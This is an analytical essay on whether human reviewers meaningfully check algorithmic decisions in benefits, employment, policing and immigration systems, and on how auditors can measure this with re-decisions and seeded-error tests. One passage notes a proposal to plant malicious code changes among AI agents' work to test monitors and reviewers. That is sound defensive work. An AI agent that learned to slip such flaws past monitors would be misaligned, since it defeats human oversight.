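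The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises organisations to test how much time reviewers need before using an algorithm. Green proposes testing people and software together. The benefits office could extend that test by randomly assigning old files to time limits of 2, 4.5, 10 and 20 minutes and comparing the catch rate and false-alarm rate at each limit. The test should include full working days, since a reviewer who does well on the first ten files may do worse on the eightieth.

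The results would show how many more errors reviewers catch when they have more time. Suppose they caught 60 per cent of errors in 4.5 minutes and 80 per cent in 20, while rejecting the same number of correct recommendations. Each week, the longer review would save another 40 people from wrongly losing their payments and take about 517 more hours, or 13 hours for each of those people. Deciding whether to pay for those hours means weighing public money against the harm of losing a benefit. The office might prevent more errors for the same money by getting the certificates into the software. If reviewers still caught only 60 per cent of errors in 20 minutes, they would probably need more information rather than more time.

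Once the system is in use, the office should compare its logs with the test. The logs should show the time spent on each case, because a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on one file and ten seconds on each of the next nine still averages more than two minutes per file. They should also show which documents the reviewer opened. This cannot prove that the reviewer read them, but a 12-second approval of a file with 30 pages of medical letters is good evidence that the reviewer did not read the letters.

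## Whether reviewers are free to overrule the system

A reviewer who has found an error and had time to confirm it still has to reject the recommendation. Organisations nearly always say their reviewers are free to do this, but the available figures suggest that they seldom do. In Poland, reviewers seldom rejected the software's recommendations even though many job centres thought it was useless.

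### Permission, controls and consequences

A reviewer has *formal authority* if the rules allow them to change the outcome. Ofqual's external advisers, for instance, lacked it.

*Technical authority* means that the software lets the reviewer make the change, and that the change takes effect. A reviewer lacks it if the screen has no way to reject a recommendation, or if nobody has explained where to find the control. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that a screen offering only "yes" or "no" can rule out a tailored solution that the same employee might have reached before the algorithm was introduced. The EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software sometimes pushed its nose down unexpectedly. Pilots who had received too little information and training hesitated or struggled to override the software. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

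*Practical authority* means that reviewers can overrule the system without facing unfair burdens. It is fair to require an official who changes a decision about someone's income to think about it and give a reason. A burden is unfair if it falls only on reviewers who disagree with the software, or if it is a penalty for a reasonable rejection that later proves mistaken. This is the hardest kind of authority for an outsider to see, because it depends on managers, targets and what happened to the last reviewer who overruled the system.

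### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each eligible for different help. Those in the third group, around 30 per cent of the total, could expect very little help in practice. Employees in almost 350 job centres interviewed people and entered their answers. The software then calculated a score from 24 pieces of data and recommended a group, which the employee could accept or refuse.

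Early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that employees overrode just under one result in 100. Figures published later put the rate below 4 per cent. The job centres did not think the software was usually right, which could otherwise explain the low rate. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of them said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low rate mostly to a lack of time, and partly to fear of what supervisors would do if someone later questioned the decision.

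The system gave employees some reason to be afraid. They had to justify a decision only if it differed from the recommendation. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, their handbook stated that the system recorded every change. One employee from the pilot study recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles, because "the Ministry will check it" and they would have to explain themselves.

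Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why employees who were critical of the algorithm still hesitated to overrule it. They found that this hesitation depended on government policy and on how each job centre was run, and that some employees worked around the software without openly correcting it. An employee could, for instance, enter answers that would put a jobseeker in the group the employee wanted. This may have helped the jobseeker, but the log then showed that the employee had agreed with the algorithm, and the ministry did not learn about the fault.

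A later analysis of the same system, *How Context Matters*, sorts the influences on employees into four types: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training people to resist automation bias would have dealt with few of them. The local differences AlgorithmWatch describes also suggest that management mattered. Although all employees had the same software and the same formal right to overrule it, in many areas the computer's result was in effect the decision, while in others employees treated it as one part of a broader assessment.

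*Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that the ministry left the final decision to employees but introduced profiling partly to make their decisions more uniform. These aims were hard to combine. To the ministry, an employee who often overrode the software could look like the problem it was introduced to solve.

Poland abolished the system in 2019. In 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled that parliament should have specified in a statute which data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The tribunal did not base its ruling on whether employees were really free to refuse.

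### Catalan prisons and Spanish police

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will commit another violent offence. Staff can change the risk level it produces, and they did so in 3.2 per cent of cases, according to Catalan justice department figures that appeared in the Spanish press in 2021.

Spanish police use VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner, and the risk level it assigns determines how much protection a woman receives. Officers could raise the level but not lower it. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the software's level in about 95 per cent of cases. The interior ministry introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in 2025, so this figure describes the older system.

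These rates are not directly comparable with each other or with Poland's. VioGén's officers could depart from the score in only one direction. In all three systems, staff also supplied some of the answers behind the score, so they could have influenced it before deciding whether to override it. Even so, staff in all three had a written right to disagree with the score and clearly did not use it often.

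### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends which immigration cases officials should consider next and what action might be appropriate. According to *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, so a mistaken acceptance becomes final sooner. The group asks what would stop officials who face targets and backlogs from approving recommendations because it is less work.

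The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on a freedom of information request about IPIC, records the Home Office's statement that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations. The department also said that accepting a recommendation does not start any action, because an official must still enter the action in a separate casework system. The ICO accepted this explanation, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents and did not need to find out how officials behave under pressure.

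Both accounts could be true. A department can have no target for acceptances and still press staff to finish cases quickly, and it can encourage rejections in a user guide while making them slower than acceptances. The separate casework system is a useful safeguard if officials reconsider the case when they enter the action, but not if they just copy it over. None of this shows how often staff reject IPIC's recommendations.

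Privacy International complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, used in reviewing electronic monitoring. It argued that unclear guidance and "design nudges" led staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions might be solely automated. Lawyers acting for migrants supported the complaint and, according to Privacy International, said that officials sometimes accepted IPIC's recommendations without recording reasons. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could face a ban on unlawful use of the tools. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* gives no outcome. The complaint relied partly on the UK's version of Article 22, which has since been replaced.

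### How a permitted override becomes a rare one

The most obvious deterrent is extra work. *Between the Algorithm's Recommendation and the Individual's Will* describes how an organisation can make it harder to depart from a machine's recommendation by shifting the burden of justification. Suppose the benefits office required a ten-minute written explanation for each rejection and none for an acceptance. The reviewers in the earlier example reject 210 recommendations a week, so the explanations would take up 35 of their 150 hours. A reviewer who was already behind would have a strong reason to accept doubtful recommendations.

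Targets further discourage reviewers from overruling the system because the extra minutes an override takes can threaten their jobs. A target can also apply to the outcome itself. Former naviHealth case managers said theirs were tied to the lengths of stay that nH Predict projected. Logging discourages disagreement if managers examine only the cases where reviewers rejected the system's output. Hierarchy also matters, particularly when an override needs approval from a manager whose performance figures it will worsen.

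Reviewers may also be afraid of being wrong on their own. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overruling the system in case its recommendation later turns out to have been correct. They would then be alone in their mistake, whereas if they had accepted a bad recommendation, they could point to the software and to every colleague who would have done the same.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let *p* be the chance, in the reviewer's judgement, that a recommendation is wrong. Let *A* be the cost of accepting a wrong recommendation and *R* the cost of rejecting a right one. Rejecting is the better choice when:

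*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, which is the same as *p* > *R* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

If the benefits office considers a wrongful stop 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful payment, its reviewers should reject any recommendation to stop payments that has at least a 29 per cent chance of being wrong. But a reviewer may be thinking of the trouble they could get into themselves. If wrongly rejecting would get them into three times as much trouble as wrongly accepting, they will reject only when they are at least 75 per cent sure the recommendation is wrong. They will then approve many stops that they believe are more likely wrong than right.

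The table applies this to reviewers who are as good at recognising errors as those in the earlier example, assuming they judge the chances accurately.

| What the reviewer weighs | Chance of error needed to reject | Wrong stops caught, of 200 | Right stops undone, of 1,800 | Share of all recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office's view: a wrongful stop is 2.4 times as bad | 29% | 120 | 90 | 10.5% |
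| Both mistakes cost the same | 50% | 83 | 32 | 5.8% |
| Wrongly rejecting costs the reviewer three times as much | 75% | 43 | 7 | 2.5% |

The reviewers in the bottom row see the errors as well as those in the top row, but 77 more people wrongly lose their payments each week. Their override rate is also close to the Polish and Catalan figures, which shows that a fairly modest imbalance in blame would be enough to produce rates like these. This does not prove that fear explains the Polish and Catalan figures, since very accurate software would also give staff little to reject.

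### Judges who use their freedom

Removing every deterrent to overruling the system would not necessarily produce better decisions. American judges have far more freedom than benefits reviewers to disagree with software, and some have used that freedom badly.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. It made release without a money payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but judges could override it. The economist Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also followed the default more often than judges elsewhere in the state. The freedom to override therefore added inconsistency and racial disparity.

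In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac study Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing people for certain felonies. They found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as high-risk.

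These judges may not have been making mistakes. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people seem less culpable, and the tool predicted only reoffending. Scoring the judges by how well they prevented crime would count this leniency as error. The Kentucky disparity cannot be defended this way, because a defendant's race is not a reason to detain them. To judge whether its reviewers override well, an organisation must first decide which reasons for overriding it considers legitimate.

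Judges in bail cases face the imbalance in blame too. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the case may be in the news the next day, but hardly anyone hears about a defendant who was kept in jail and would have caused no trouble. This pushes judges towards detention, whatever the software recommends.

The best counterexample is the call workers in Allegheny County, who were more likely to override miscalculated scores. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising that research, notes that freedom to overrule the system works better where people have experience of making the decisions without the software. But judges have plenty of that experience too. A more likely explanation is that the call workers had other information about the family, while a judge at a brief bail hearing often has little more than the charge, the criminal record and an impression of the defendant.

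### Making overrides both safe and consistent

An office could require reviewers to justify accepting a recommendation as fully as rejecting one. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens already suggests training reviewers to justify either choice. In the benefits office, two minutes of writing for every file would use about 67 of the 150 weekly hours, which is too much. Naming the document or fact that settled the case might take 30 seconds, or about 17 hours a week. This would remove the penalty for disagreeing and make inconsistency easier to spot, for instance if one reviewer kept rejecting recommendations without pointing to any evidence. Reviewers may still paste in the same reason every time, so someone has to read a sample.

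A second reviewer can help with both worries. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends sharing decisions among a team so that no one person carries the whole burden, which should reduce the fear of being wrong alone. A colleague may also notice a prejudice that the first reviewer misses. But if the office sends only rejections to a second reviewer, it adds another penalty for disagreeing. It could instead send all 210 rejections and 210 randomly chosen acceptances, which would take 31.5 hours a week at 4.5 minutes each. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first one's answer, since otherwise they may defer to a colleague instead of the software.

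VioGén's rule that officers could raise a risk level but not lower it is another compromise. It restricts discretion only in the direction that could leave a woman without protection. The benefits office could similarly let any reviewer keep a payment going, but require two people to stop one that the software had not flagged. But errors in the permitted direction go largely unchecked. Police who raised too many risk levels would have less protection to offer the women in most danger, and overly generous benefits reviewers would waste public money.

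Some cases are too difficult for a reviewer to decide alone, so reviewers need someone to send them to. Escalation works only if it is not used to suppress disagreement. The person who receives the case should have a deadline, record the reason for their decision and, preferably, not be the manager whose targets depend on the outcome.

Protection from reprisal is harder to put into a rule. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants reviewers to be safe from punishment but still subject to quality checks. Judging reviewers on what they knew and did at the time, rather than on whether the software later proved right, would probably reconcile the two. A reviewer who phoned the claimant, found good evidence of illness and continued the payment did the job properly, even if the evidence turned out to be forged. A reviewer who accepts or rejects files without opening them should have to answer for it.

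The logs that frightened Polish employees are also necessary for telling careful reviewers from careless ones. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that monitoring can discourage people from questioning an algorithm, but thinks organisations can lessen this effect through how they carry out the monitoring and explain it. The office could tell reviewers what it records and who reads it, and examine acceptances as closely as rejections. It could also say in training that a reasoned rejection will not count against anyone, though reviewers will believe this only if it matches what they see happen to their colleagues.

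### Stopping the whole system

Overriding a recommendation changes one person's outcome but does not change the software. If the benefits software ignores medical certificates, a reviewer can reject every benefit stop they recognise as wrong, but the software will produce another 2,000 recommendations with the same fault the following week.

The Polish system shows the limits of individual overrides. According to internal documents, the ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 60 per cent of unemployed people in the middle group and 20 per cent in each of the others. In 2015 it changed the proportions to 70 and 15 per cent, which it estimated would affect hundreds of thousands of people. An employee could move one person to a different group but could not change the proportions, which the ministry had not disclosed.

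The AI Act provides for stopping a high-risk system as well as overriding it. But Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both the GDPR and the AI Act pay too little attention to the quality of oversight and to how overseers fit into an organisation's governance. For example, a junior reviewer would hardly dare to press a stop button if it halted the whole office's work and nobody had said when pressing it was justified.

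The office should therefore decide in advance who can stop the software, what evidence they need and what happens next. It might let any reviewer report a fault they suspect affects many cases, and require a named manager to decide within a day whether to pause the software's decisions on that type of case. Ten rejections in a week for the same missing document could automatically send the question to the manager, so no reviewer would have to report the fault alone.

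A pause is also expensive. If the office stopped using all the recommendations for a week and kept paying everyone, it would protect the 200 people who still qualified but also pay 1,800 who did not. A manager judged on savings will be tempted to wait for more evidence before pausing. It would be better to give the power to pause to someone without a savings target, and to let them pause only the cases that involve illness while staff investigate the missing certificates.

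## How an audit tests whether the check works

A rule for pausing the software is of little use if reviewers never notice the fault that should trigger it. To find out whether they would, the benefits office can confirm that reviewers have the information, time and authority they need, or it can give them cases with known errors and count how many they catch. The first method is much cheaper, and most official guidance relies on it, but only the second gives the office a catch rate.

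### Checklists or experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range of ways to test oversight, from checklists to empirical studies. At one end, an auditor turns Article 14 of the AI Act into a checklist: someone has told the overseer about automation bias, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. At the other end, researchers observe overseers for a set period and measure whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when they should and correct the decision accurately.

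Auditors already use checklists for other products, and even a small firm can complete one, but a check can satisfy every item and still catch no errors. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes items such as confirming that a human operator can take control of the system at any time and ensuring that the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements. The benefits office could pass both while its reviewers approved all 200 wrong stops a week. A longer list would not necessarily help. Langer and colleagues point out that one could keep adding requirements indefinitely, such as rules about the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

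Experiments need people trained in research methods, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the checklist gives no clear answer. That would miss the most worrying case, an office with perfect paperwork whose reviewers catch very few errors. It seems safer to choose based on the stakes, and to run an experiment on any system that can stop someone's income, however good its checklist looks.

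They also warn that without a testable standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can always say in hindsight that it did its best. The benefits office can guard against this by writing down, before the test, the catch rate and false-alarm rate it would accept and what it will do if the reviewers fall short.

### What regulators and standards bodies recommend

The EDPS states that its checklist, issued in May 2026, is not meant for formal compliance assessment, but several items address how well oversight works in practice. Institutions should set performance indicators for oversight, such as an error detection rate, and report them to management. They should also record how often reviewers disagree with each other and measure how quickly and accurately reviewers respond to planted anomalies. The EDPS gives no figure for a good detection rate.

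It also recommends auditing a fixed share of the decision logs, such as 10 per cent. A percentage is an awkward target, because the precision of a sample depends mainly on how many files are in it. Ten per cent would give the benefits office 200 files a week, but an agency that made 50 decisions a week would get only five.

In *Human review*, part of its AI audit framework, the ICO, the UK regulator, expects organisations to log every override with the reasons for it and to make reviewers independent enough to influence senior decisions. It also expects a written test plan with a sampling method, a sample size, a target accuracy rate and a tolerance for error. The accuracy and error targets apply to the system's outputs, but the ICO sets no target for the share of wrong outputs that reviewers should catch. It lists "mystery shopping" only as an option.

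The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) explains that method more fully. A mystery shopper in retail poses as a customer to check the service. The AP's version is a seeded-error test in which the organisation repeatedly introduces misleading data or wrong outputs and checks whether reviewers detect them. The AP also advises organisations to track complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. It considers the override rate a simple measure that can be a starting point for further investigation.

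Technical standards may eventually settle how much testing is enough. EU law presumes that a provider who follows an officially listed European standard meets the AI Act requirements that the standard covers. In spring 2025, according to Langer and colleagues, the European bodies CEN and CENELEC were still developing a trustworthiness framework that would cover human oversight. The international bodies ISO and IEC had a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42105, at the early committee-draft stage. The EU gave slow progress on the European standards as one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties. In March 2026, Gaube and colleagues still described the criteria for compliant oversight as difficult to turn into tests. If a final standard requires only documented procedures, the legal presumption will protect organisations that have never tested their reviewers.

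### Documents, interviews and the Dutch government study

Nearly every audit starts with documents and interviews, which can show who is supposed to be accountable, what training reviewers had and how many files they handle. They are weaker evidence of how well reviewers check, because those who defer to the software may not realize it.

Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, studied automated risk selection in Dutch public bodies, which uses software to pick out applications or people for an official to examine more closely. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 86 bodies and received 36 complete replies. Of the 50 bodies that answered the question of whether they used such tools, 22 per cent said yes, 68 per cent said no and 10 per cent did not know.

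The researchers then held group interviews with eleven bodies, almost all of which said that their process included meaningful human involvement. One interviewee said that human involvement can consist of initialling whatever the computer decided. At another body, officials received no explanation of what the system had done, and the interviewee conceded that this fell just short of the AP's standard. A third body had recently replaced a fixed series of steps with a process that allows some judgement.

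The study does not show whether any of these officials catch errors, and Drouen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate how the bodies use the tools in practice. Many interviewees believed that selection had no effect on how an official then treated the file. This may be true, particularly as most of the tools only determine which cases officials look at first, but it can be tested. One body already hides the score from its advisers and mixes in randomly chosen clients without telling them which ones. A body that shows officials why it selected a file could hide the reason from half of them and compare the two groups' decisions.

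The Dutch tax authority's answers to the regulator have the same weakness. *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (AP, 2025), the explanation attached to the regulator's August 2025 letter, lists more than 100 selection tools in use. The tax authority reported human involvement for over three quarters of them and none for almost 15 per cent, and it did not know whether a few had any. The regulator did not accept these answers as proof of meaningful involvement. It also told the tax authority to find out whether the tools without human involvement made automated decisions with significant effects.

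### Timing logs and override rates

Auditors can use logs to find reviews that were far too short, without relying on anyone's honesty. But logs cannot show that a 12-minute review succeeded, because the reviewer might have spent that time reading carefully, struggling with the screen or taking a break.

The override rate is the most popular measure of human review, and it proves surprisingly little. It mixes the errors that reviewers catch with the sound decisions that they undo:

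override rate = *e* × *H* + (1 − *e*) × *F*

The override rate is *eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*, where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *H* is the catch rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. In the benefits office, it is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 10.5 per cent. An auditor who knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. Even if the auditor knows the error rate too, reviewers with very different catch and false-alarm rates can have the same override rate.

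| Reviewers who change 210 of 2,000 cases | Wrong stops caught, of 200 | Right stops undone, of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch every error | 200 | 10 |
| Perform as in the earlier example | 120 | 90 |
| Choose files at random | 21 | 189 |
| Reject only sound recommendations | 0 | 210 |

All four groups have an override rate of 10.5 per cent, but the third group could get the same results by choosing its overrides at random. A manager who reported the rate as evidence of active human oversight would be giving an accurate figure that doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors.

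A very low override rate is more informative. Reviewers who change 1 per cent of cases change 20 files a week, so they catch at most 20 of the 200 errors. The catch rate cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If someone has measured how often the software is wrong, an auditor can therefore use a low override rate to show that a check is failing. But no override rate is enough to show that the check works. A high one may only mean that the software is bad, and the EDPS advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

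An auditor can also compare the override rates of reviewers who receive randomly assigned files. If one reviewer rejects 2 per cent of recommendations and another rejects 20 per cent, they are applying different standards, and the auditor should find out why.

### Deciding a sample again

To learn how many errors the first reviewer missed, someone has to decide a sample of the cases again. In a blind re-decision, a second person examines each file without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's answer, and the auditor compares the results. The sample must include recommendations the first reviewer accepted, because the missed errors are among them.

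Suppose the auditor draws 400 of the 1,790 recommendations that reviewers accepted in a week and 100 of the 210 they rejected. If the second decisions are right, about 18 of the accepted recommendations and 57 of the rejected ones will turn out to be wrong. Scaled up to the whole week, that is about 80 missed errors and 120 caught ones, so the reviewers caught about 60 per cent of the errors.

The estimate is less precise than it looks because it rests on only 18 missed errors in a sample of 400. The true number of missed errors for the week could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 125, which would put the catch rate between 49 and 70 per cent, even before allowing for uncertainty about the rejected cases. At 20 minutes a file, the audit would take about 167 hours, more than the five reviewers work in a week.

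Its great advantage is that it uses the software's real errors. An auditor doesn't have to guess what they look like, and no one has to deceive the reviewers. Any wrong stop it uncovers is also a real person's case, which the office can put right.

Blind re-decision fails if both people rely on the same incomplete summary, so the second person needs better information than the reviewer had, perhaps obtained by contacting the claimant's doctor. Disagreement is also hard to interpret in cases that call for judgement. If two experienced officials, both working blind, disagree about one disability claim in six, the auditor can't treat every disagreement with the reviewer as the reviewer's mistake. Having three people decide some files would at least show how much disagreement is normal.

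### Decisions made without the system

An auditor can also withhold the software's recommendation from reviewers on randomly chosen files. The office can then see whether the software is changing their decisions and whether it improves them. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, also proposes the opposite comparison, between the AI system's performance with oversight and without it.

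Testing people without the software matters most when it has been doing the routine work for years. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of hospitals that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so the fall may reflect lost skill, less effort or different patients.

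In a mathematical model, Gan and Gan show how an ordinary test could hide such a loss. They compare organisations whose staff check work with the help of automated checkers of differing quality. With the best checker, the organisation detects 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, but it stops paying for routine practice and detects only 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails. With the worst checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75 per cent. An auditor who tested both organisations only while their checkers were working would prefer the one that is far less prepared for a failure. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from a real workplace.

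Regulators of other dangerous work have dealt for longer with the problem of keeping people's skills in practice. In the United States, a reactor operator keeps a licence active by working at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, and must also pass an annual operating test. In a 2016 audit, the Transportation Department's Inspector General reported that the Federal Aviation Administration had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also remained proficient at manual flying. The agency was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, although it had been encouraging them to practise since 2013.

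The heart-sound trial showed that reviewers who score well without the system may not score well with it. Testing reviewers without the system shows whether they can make the judgement. To find out whether they stick to it, an auditor also needs to show them wrong recommendations.

### Seeded errors and the example of airport screening

In a seeded-error test, the auditor places wrong recommendations with known answers among a reviewer's normal cases. Airports have done this for more than two decades with *threat-image projection*, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into some of the X-rays of real luggage that a security officer is checking. The software then shows the officer a message about whether they caught or missed the artificial item, and records the result.

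These records can reveal problems that a policy document would not. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez analysed four months of them in 2016 and found that airport screeners detected fewer threats in longer shifts with a high flow of bags. On those shifts, performance began to fall within the first ten minutes. An airport could respond by rotating staff sooner, then check later records to see whether detection had improved.

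The records are less reliable for scoring individual employees. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger concluded in 2005 that judging individual screeners requires data pooled over many images and a large library of realistic threats. Some images are also much harder than others because of the object's angle or the clutter around it, so a screener who happened to get the hard ones would look careless.

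Inserted pictures also test only one step. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Some had carried the items on their bodies, so even officers who were good at reading X-rays could have missed them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies where automated monitors review most of the work of AI agents and pass suspicious cases to people. It proposes planting flaws, such as a malicious code change, across all of this work and measuring the share that neither the monitors nor the people catch. Companies had not yet published such a test of their human reviewers, and may not have run one.

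The benefits office should also plant errors in the records the software uses and follow each file to the end. Since Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how much it reduces harm, the office should count an error as caught only if the payment would have continued.

### Making the errors realistic

Errors that an auditor invents are often too easy to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems on ten psychology papers, each with ten planted errors drawn from a list of 62 types. The first errors were so basic that the systems found them all immediately. Making harder ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure, an omission that a careful reader should notice.

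The same is probably true of benefits. A wrong date of birth is easy to plant, and most reviewers would spot it. But the office worries about missing medical certificates, so the auditor should take files in which a certificate proved that the claimant qualified, remove the certificate from the summary, and leave it where a diligent reviewer could find it. Seeded errors are best modelled on real ones from successful appeals and blind re-decisions. Even then, the test measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to include.

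An auditor who only plants errors cannot measure how often the reviewer flags a sound recommendation as wrong. The auditor therefore also has to add sound recommendations whose correct answers are equally well established, and some of these should look suspicious.

### How many errors to seed

Suppose the auditor mixes 50 wrong recommendations and 200 correct ones into the reviewers' queues over ten weeks. The reviewers catch 30 of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly reject 10 of the correct ones.

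The measured catch rate is 60 per cent, but another 50 errors of the same kinds might have given a higher or lower rate by chance. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95 per cent of such tests. Here the interval is roughly 46 to 73 per cent, so the reviewers could be missing between 54 and 108 of the 200 wrong stops in a normal week. The false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, with an interval of about 3 to 9 per cent.

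The range narrows slowly as the number of errors grows. The auditor needs about four times as many errors to halve the range. If the reviewers caught 120 of 200 errors, it would be about 53 to 67 per cent.

This affects how the office should set its pass mark. Suppose it has decided in advance that reviewers must catch at least 70 per cent. A score of 30 out of 50 is well below that, but the range just includes 70, so a manager could argue that the reviewers were unlucky. The office should therefore also decide whether an uncertain result counts as a pass or a fail. To be confident that the true rate is above 70 per cent, it would need the reviewers to catch at least 42 of the 50.

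A score of 50 out of 50 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6 per cent. Reviewers who miss 6 per cent of errors would still have about a one in 22 chance of catching all 50, because 0.94 to the power of 50 is about 0.045. When no errors are missed, statisticians estimate the upper limit with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of errors tested. To show that reviewers miss no more than 1 per cent, the auditor would need about 300 errors, all of them caught.

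The auditor can learn very little about any one reviewer from this test. Each of the five would see only ten seeded errors, and a reviewer who caught six of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 31 to 83 per cent. The calculations also assume the errors are independent. If 40 of the 50 involved the same missing document, the auditor would mostly be measuring whether reviewers look for that document.

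### Running the test safely and honestly

Seeded errors must not hurt anyone. If the auditor attached a wrong recommendation to a live case and the reviewer missed it, the claimant's payment would stop. It is safer to use invented claimants, or old files with the names changed, and to block the system from sending letters or changing payments for them. The auditor must then remove these files from the office's statistics and from any data the vendor uses to improve the software. The EDPS accepts planted anomalies only if they can be introduced without affecting individuals or harming reviewers' performance.

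When an audit uses invented claimants, a good reviewer may want to phone them. If nobody answers, the test penalises the kind of checking the office should want. An auditor can set up a telephone line with someone to play the claimant and the doctor. This is more work, but without it the test covers only what a reviewer can learn from the screen.

The auditor can spread the seeded files over ten weeks so that reviewers can't easily identify them and take extra care. The office can tell staff that it plants errors without telling them when, but it should check whether they guessed. If reviewers spend nine minutes on seeded files and four on the rest, they have recognised them, and the catch rate overstates how many errors they normally catch. The office should also be honest about the test's purpose, because a secret test followed by disciplinary action would probably make reviewers more afraid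 of the logs. It can learn very little about one person from ten errors, which is a good statistical reason not to use the scores for discipline.

Some decisions, such as those that depend on fairness, have no agreed right answer, so the auditor should seed errors only in cases where the rules are clear, such as when a claimant plainly qualifies. In more discretionary cases, the auditor can check whether reviewers are consistent and give reasons that refer to the evidence, but should acknowledge that this does not measure the catch rate.

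The audit adds little work compared with the review itself. Reviewers need about 19 hours, spread over ten weeks, to check 250 extra files at 4.5 minutes each. Establishing the right answers at 20 minutes a file takes another 83 hours, plus the time the auditor spends on design. A small firm that makes a few dozen decisions a year could not seed 50 errors without overwhelming its real work. It would do better to share a set of test files with similar firms, or have someone re-decide every case.

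### Access and independence

An external auditor needs logs and system permissions to trace decisions, and complete files to decide cases again. Seeding requires someone with technical control of the system to insert the cases. If the vendor hosts the software, the office may be unable to grant this access unless its contract provides for it. The office should negotiate that clause before buying, while it still has some bargaining power.

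The manager whose arrangements are being tested should not design the test, because they could choose easy errors, even unintentionally. Who pays for the audit and who controls the report also matter. A network of Dutch public service providers commissioned the study by Drouen and colleagues. The interior ministry paid for it and sat on the committee that guided it, along with staff from four public bodies. The researchers took responsibility for the content, and their report contains many unwelcome findings. But in consultation with the client, they dropped a set of survey questions about specific tools and covered the subject in interviews instead. They also sent their interview notes to the participants for approval. These choices were reasonable for a first survey meant to help organisations learn. An audit that might lead a regulator to suspend a system needs more independence. The auditor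 should have full access to the evidence, and the deployer should have no right to approve the conclusions.

### What a finding should say

A useful audit finding names the condition that reviewers lack, the change that would supply it and the role that can make that change. "Human oversight needs improvement" names none of these, so nobody in particular has to act on it.

The auditor has to design the test so that it can identify the missing condition. Some seeded errors should be detectable from evidence on the screen, and others only from evidence that is harder to reach. Some reviewers should get more time than others. The auditor can also ask reviewers to note, separately from their decision, how likely they thought the recommendation was to be wrong, because a reviewer who suspected an error but accepted the recommendation has a different problem from one who noticed nothing wrong.

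| Pattern in the results | Condition probably missing | Role that can usually fix it | Remedy to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss errors when the evidence is in records they cannot open | Information | Programme manager, with the vendor | Give reviewers access, or add the records to the software |
| Reviewers catch far more errors in 20 minutes than in 4.5 | Time | Manager who sets the caseload | Hire reviewers, or send them fewer cases |
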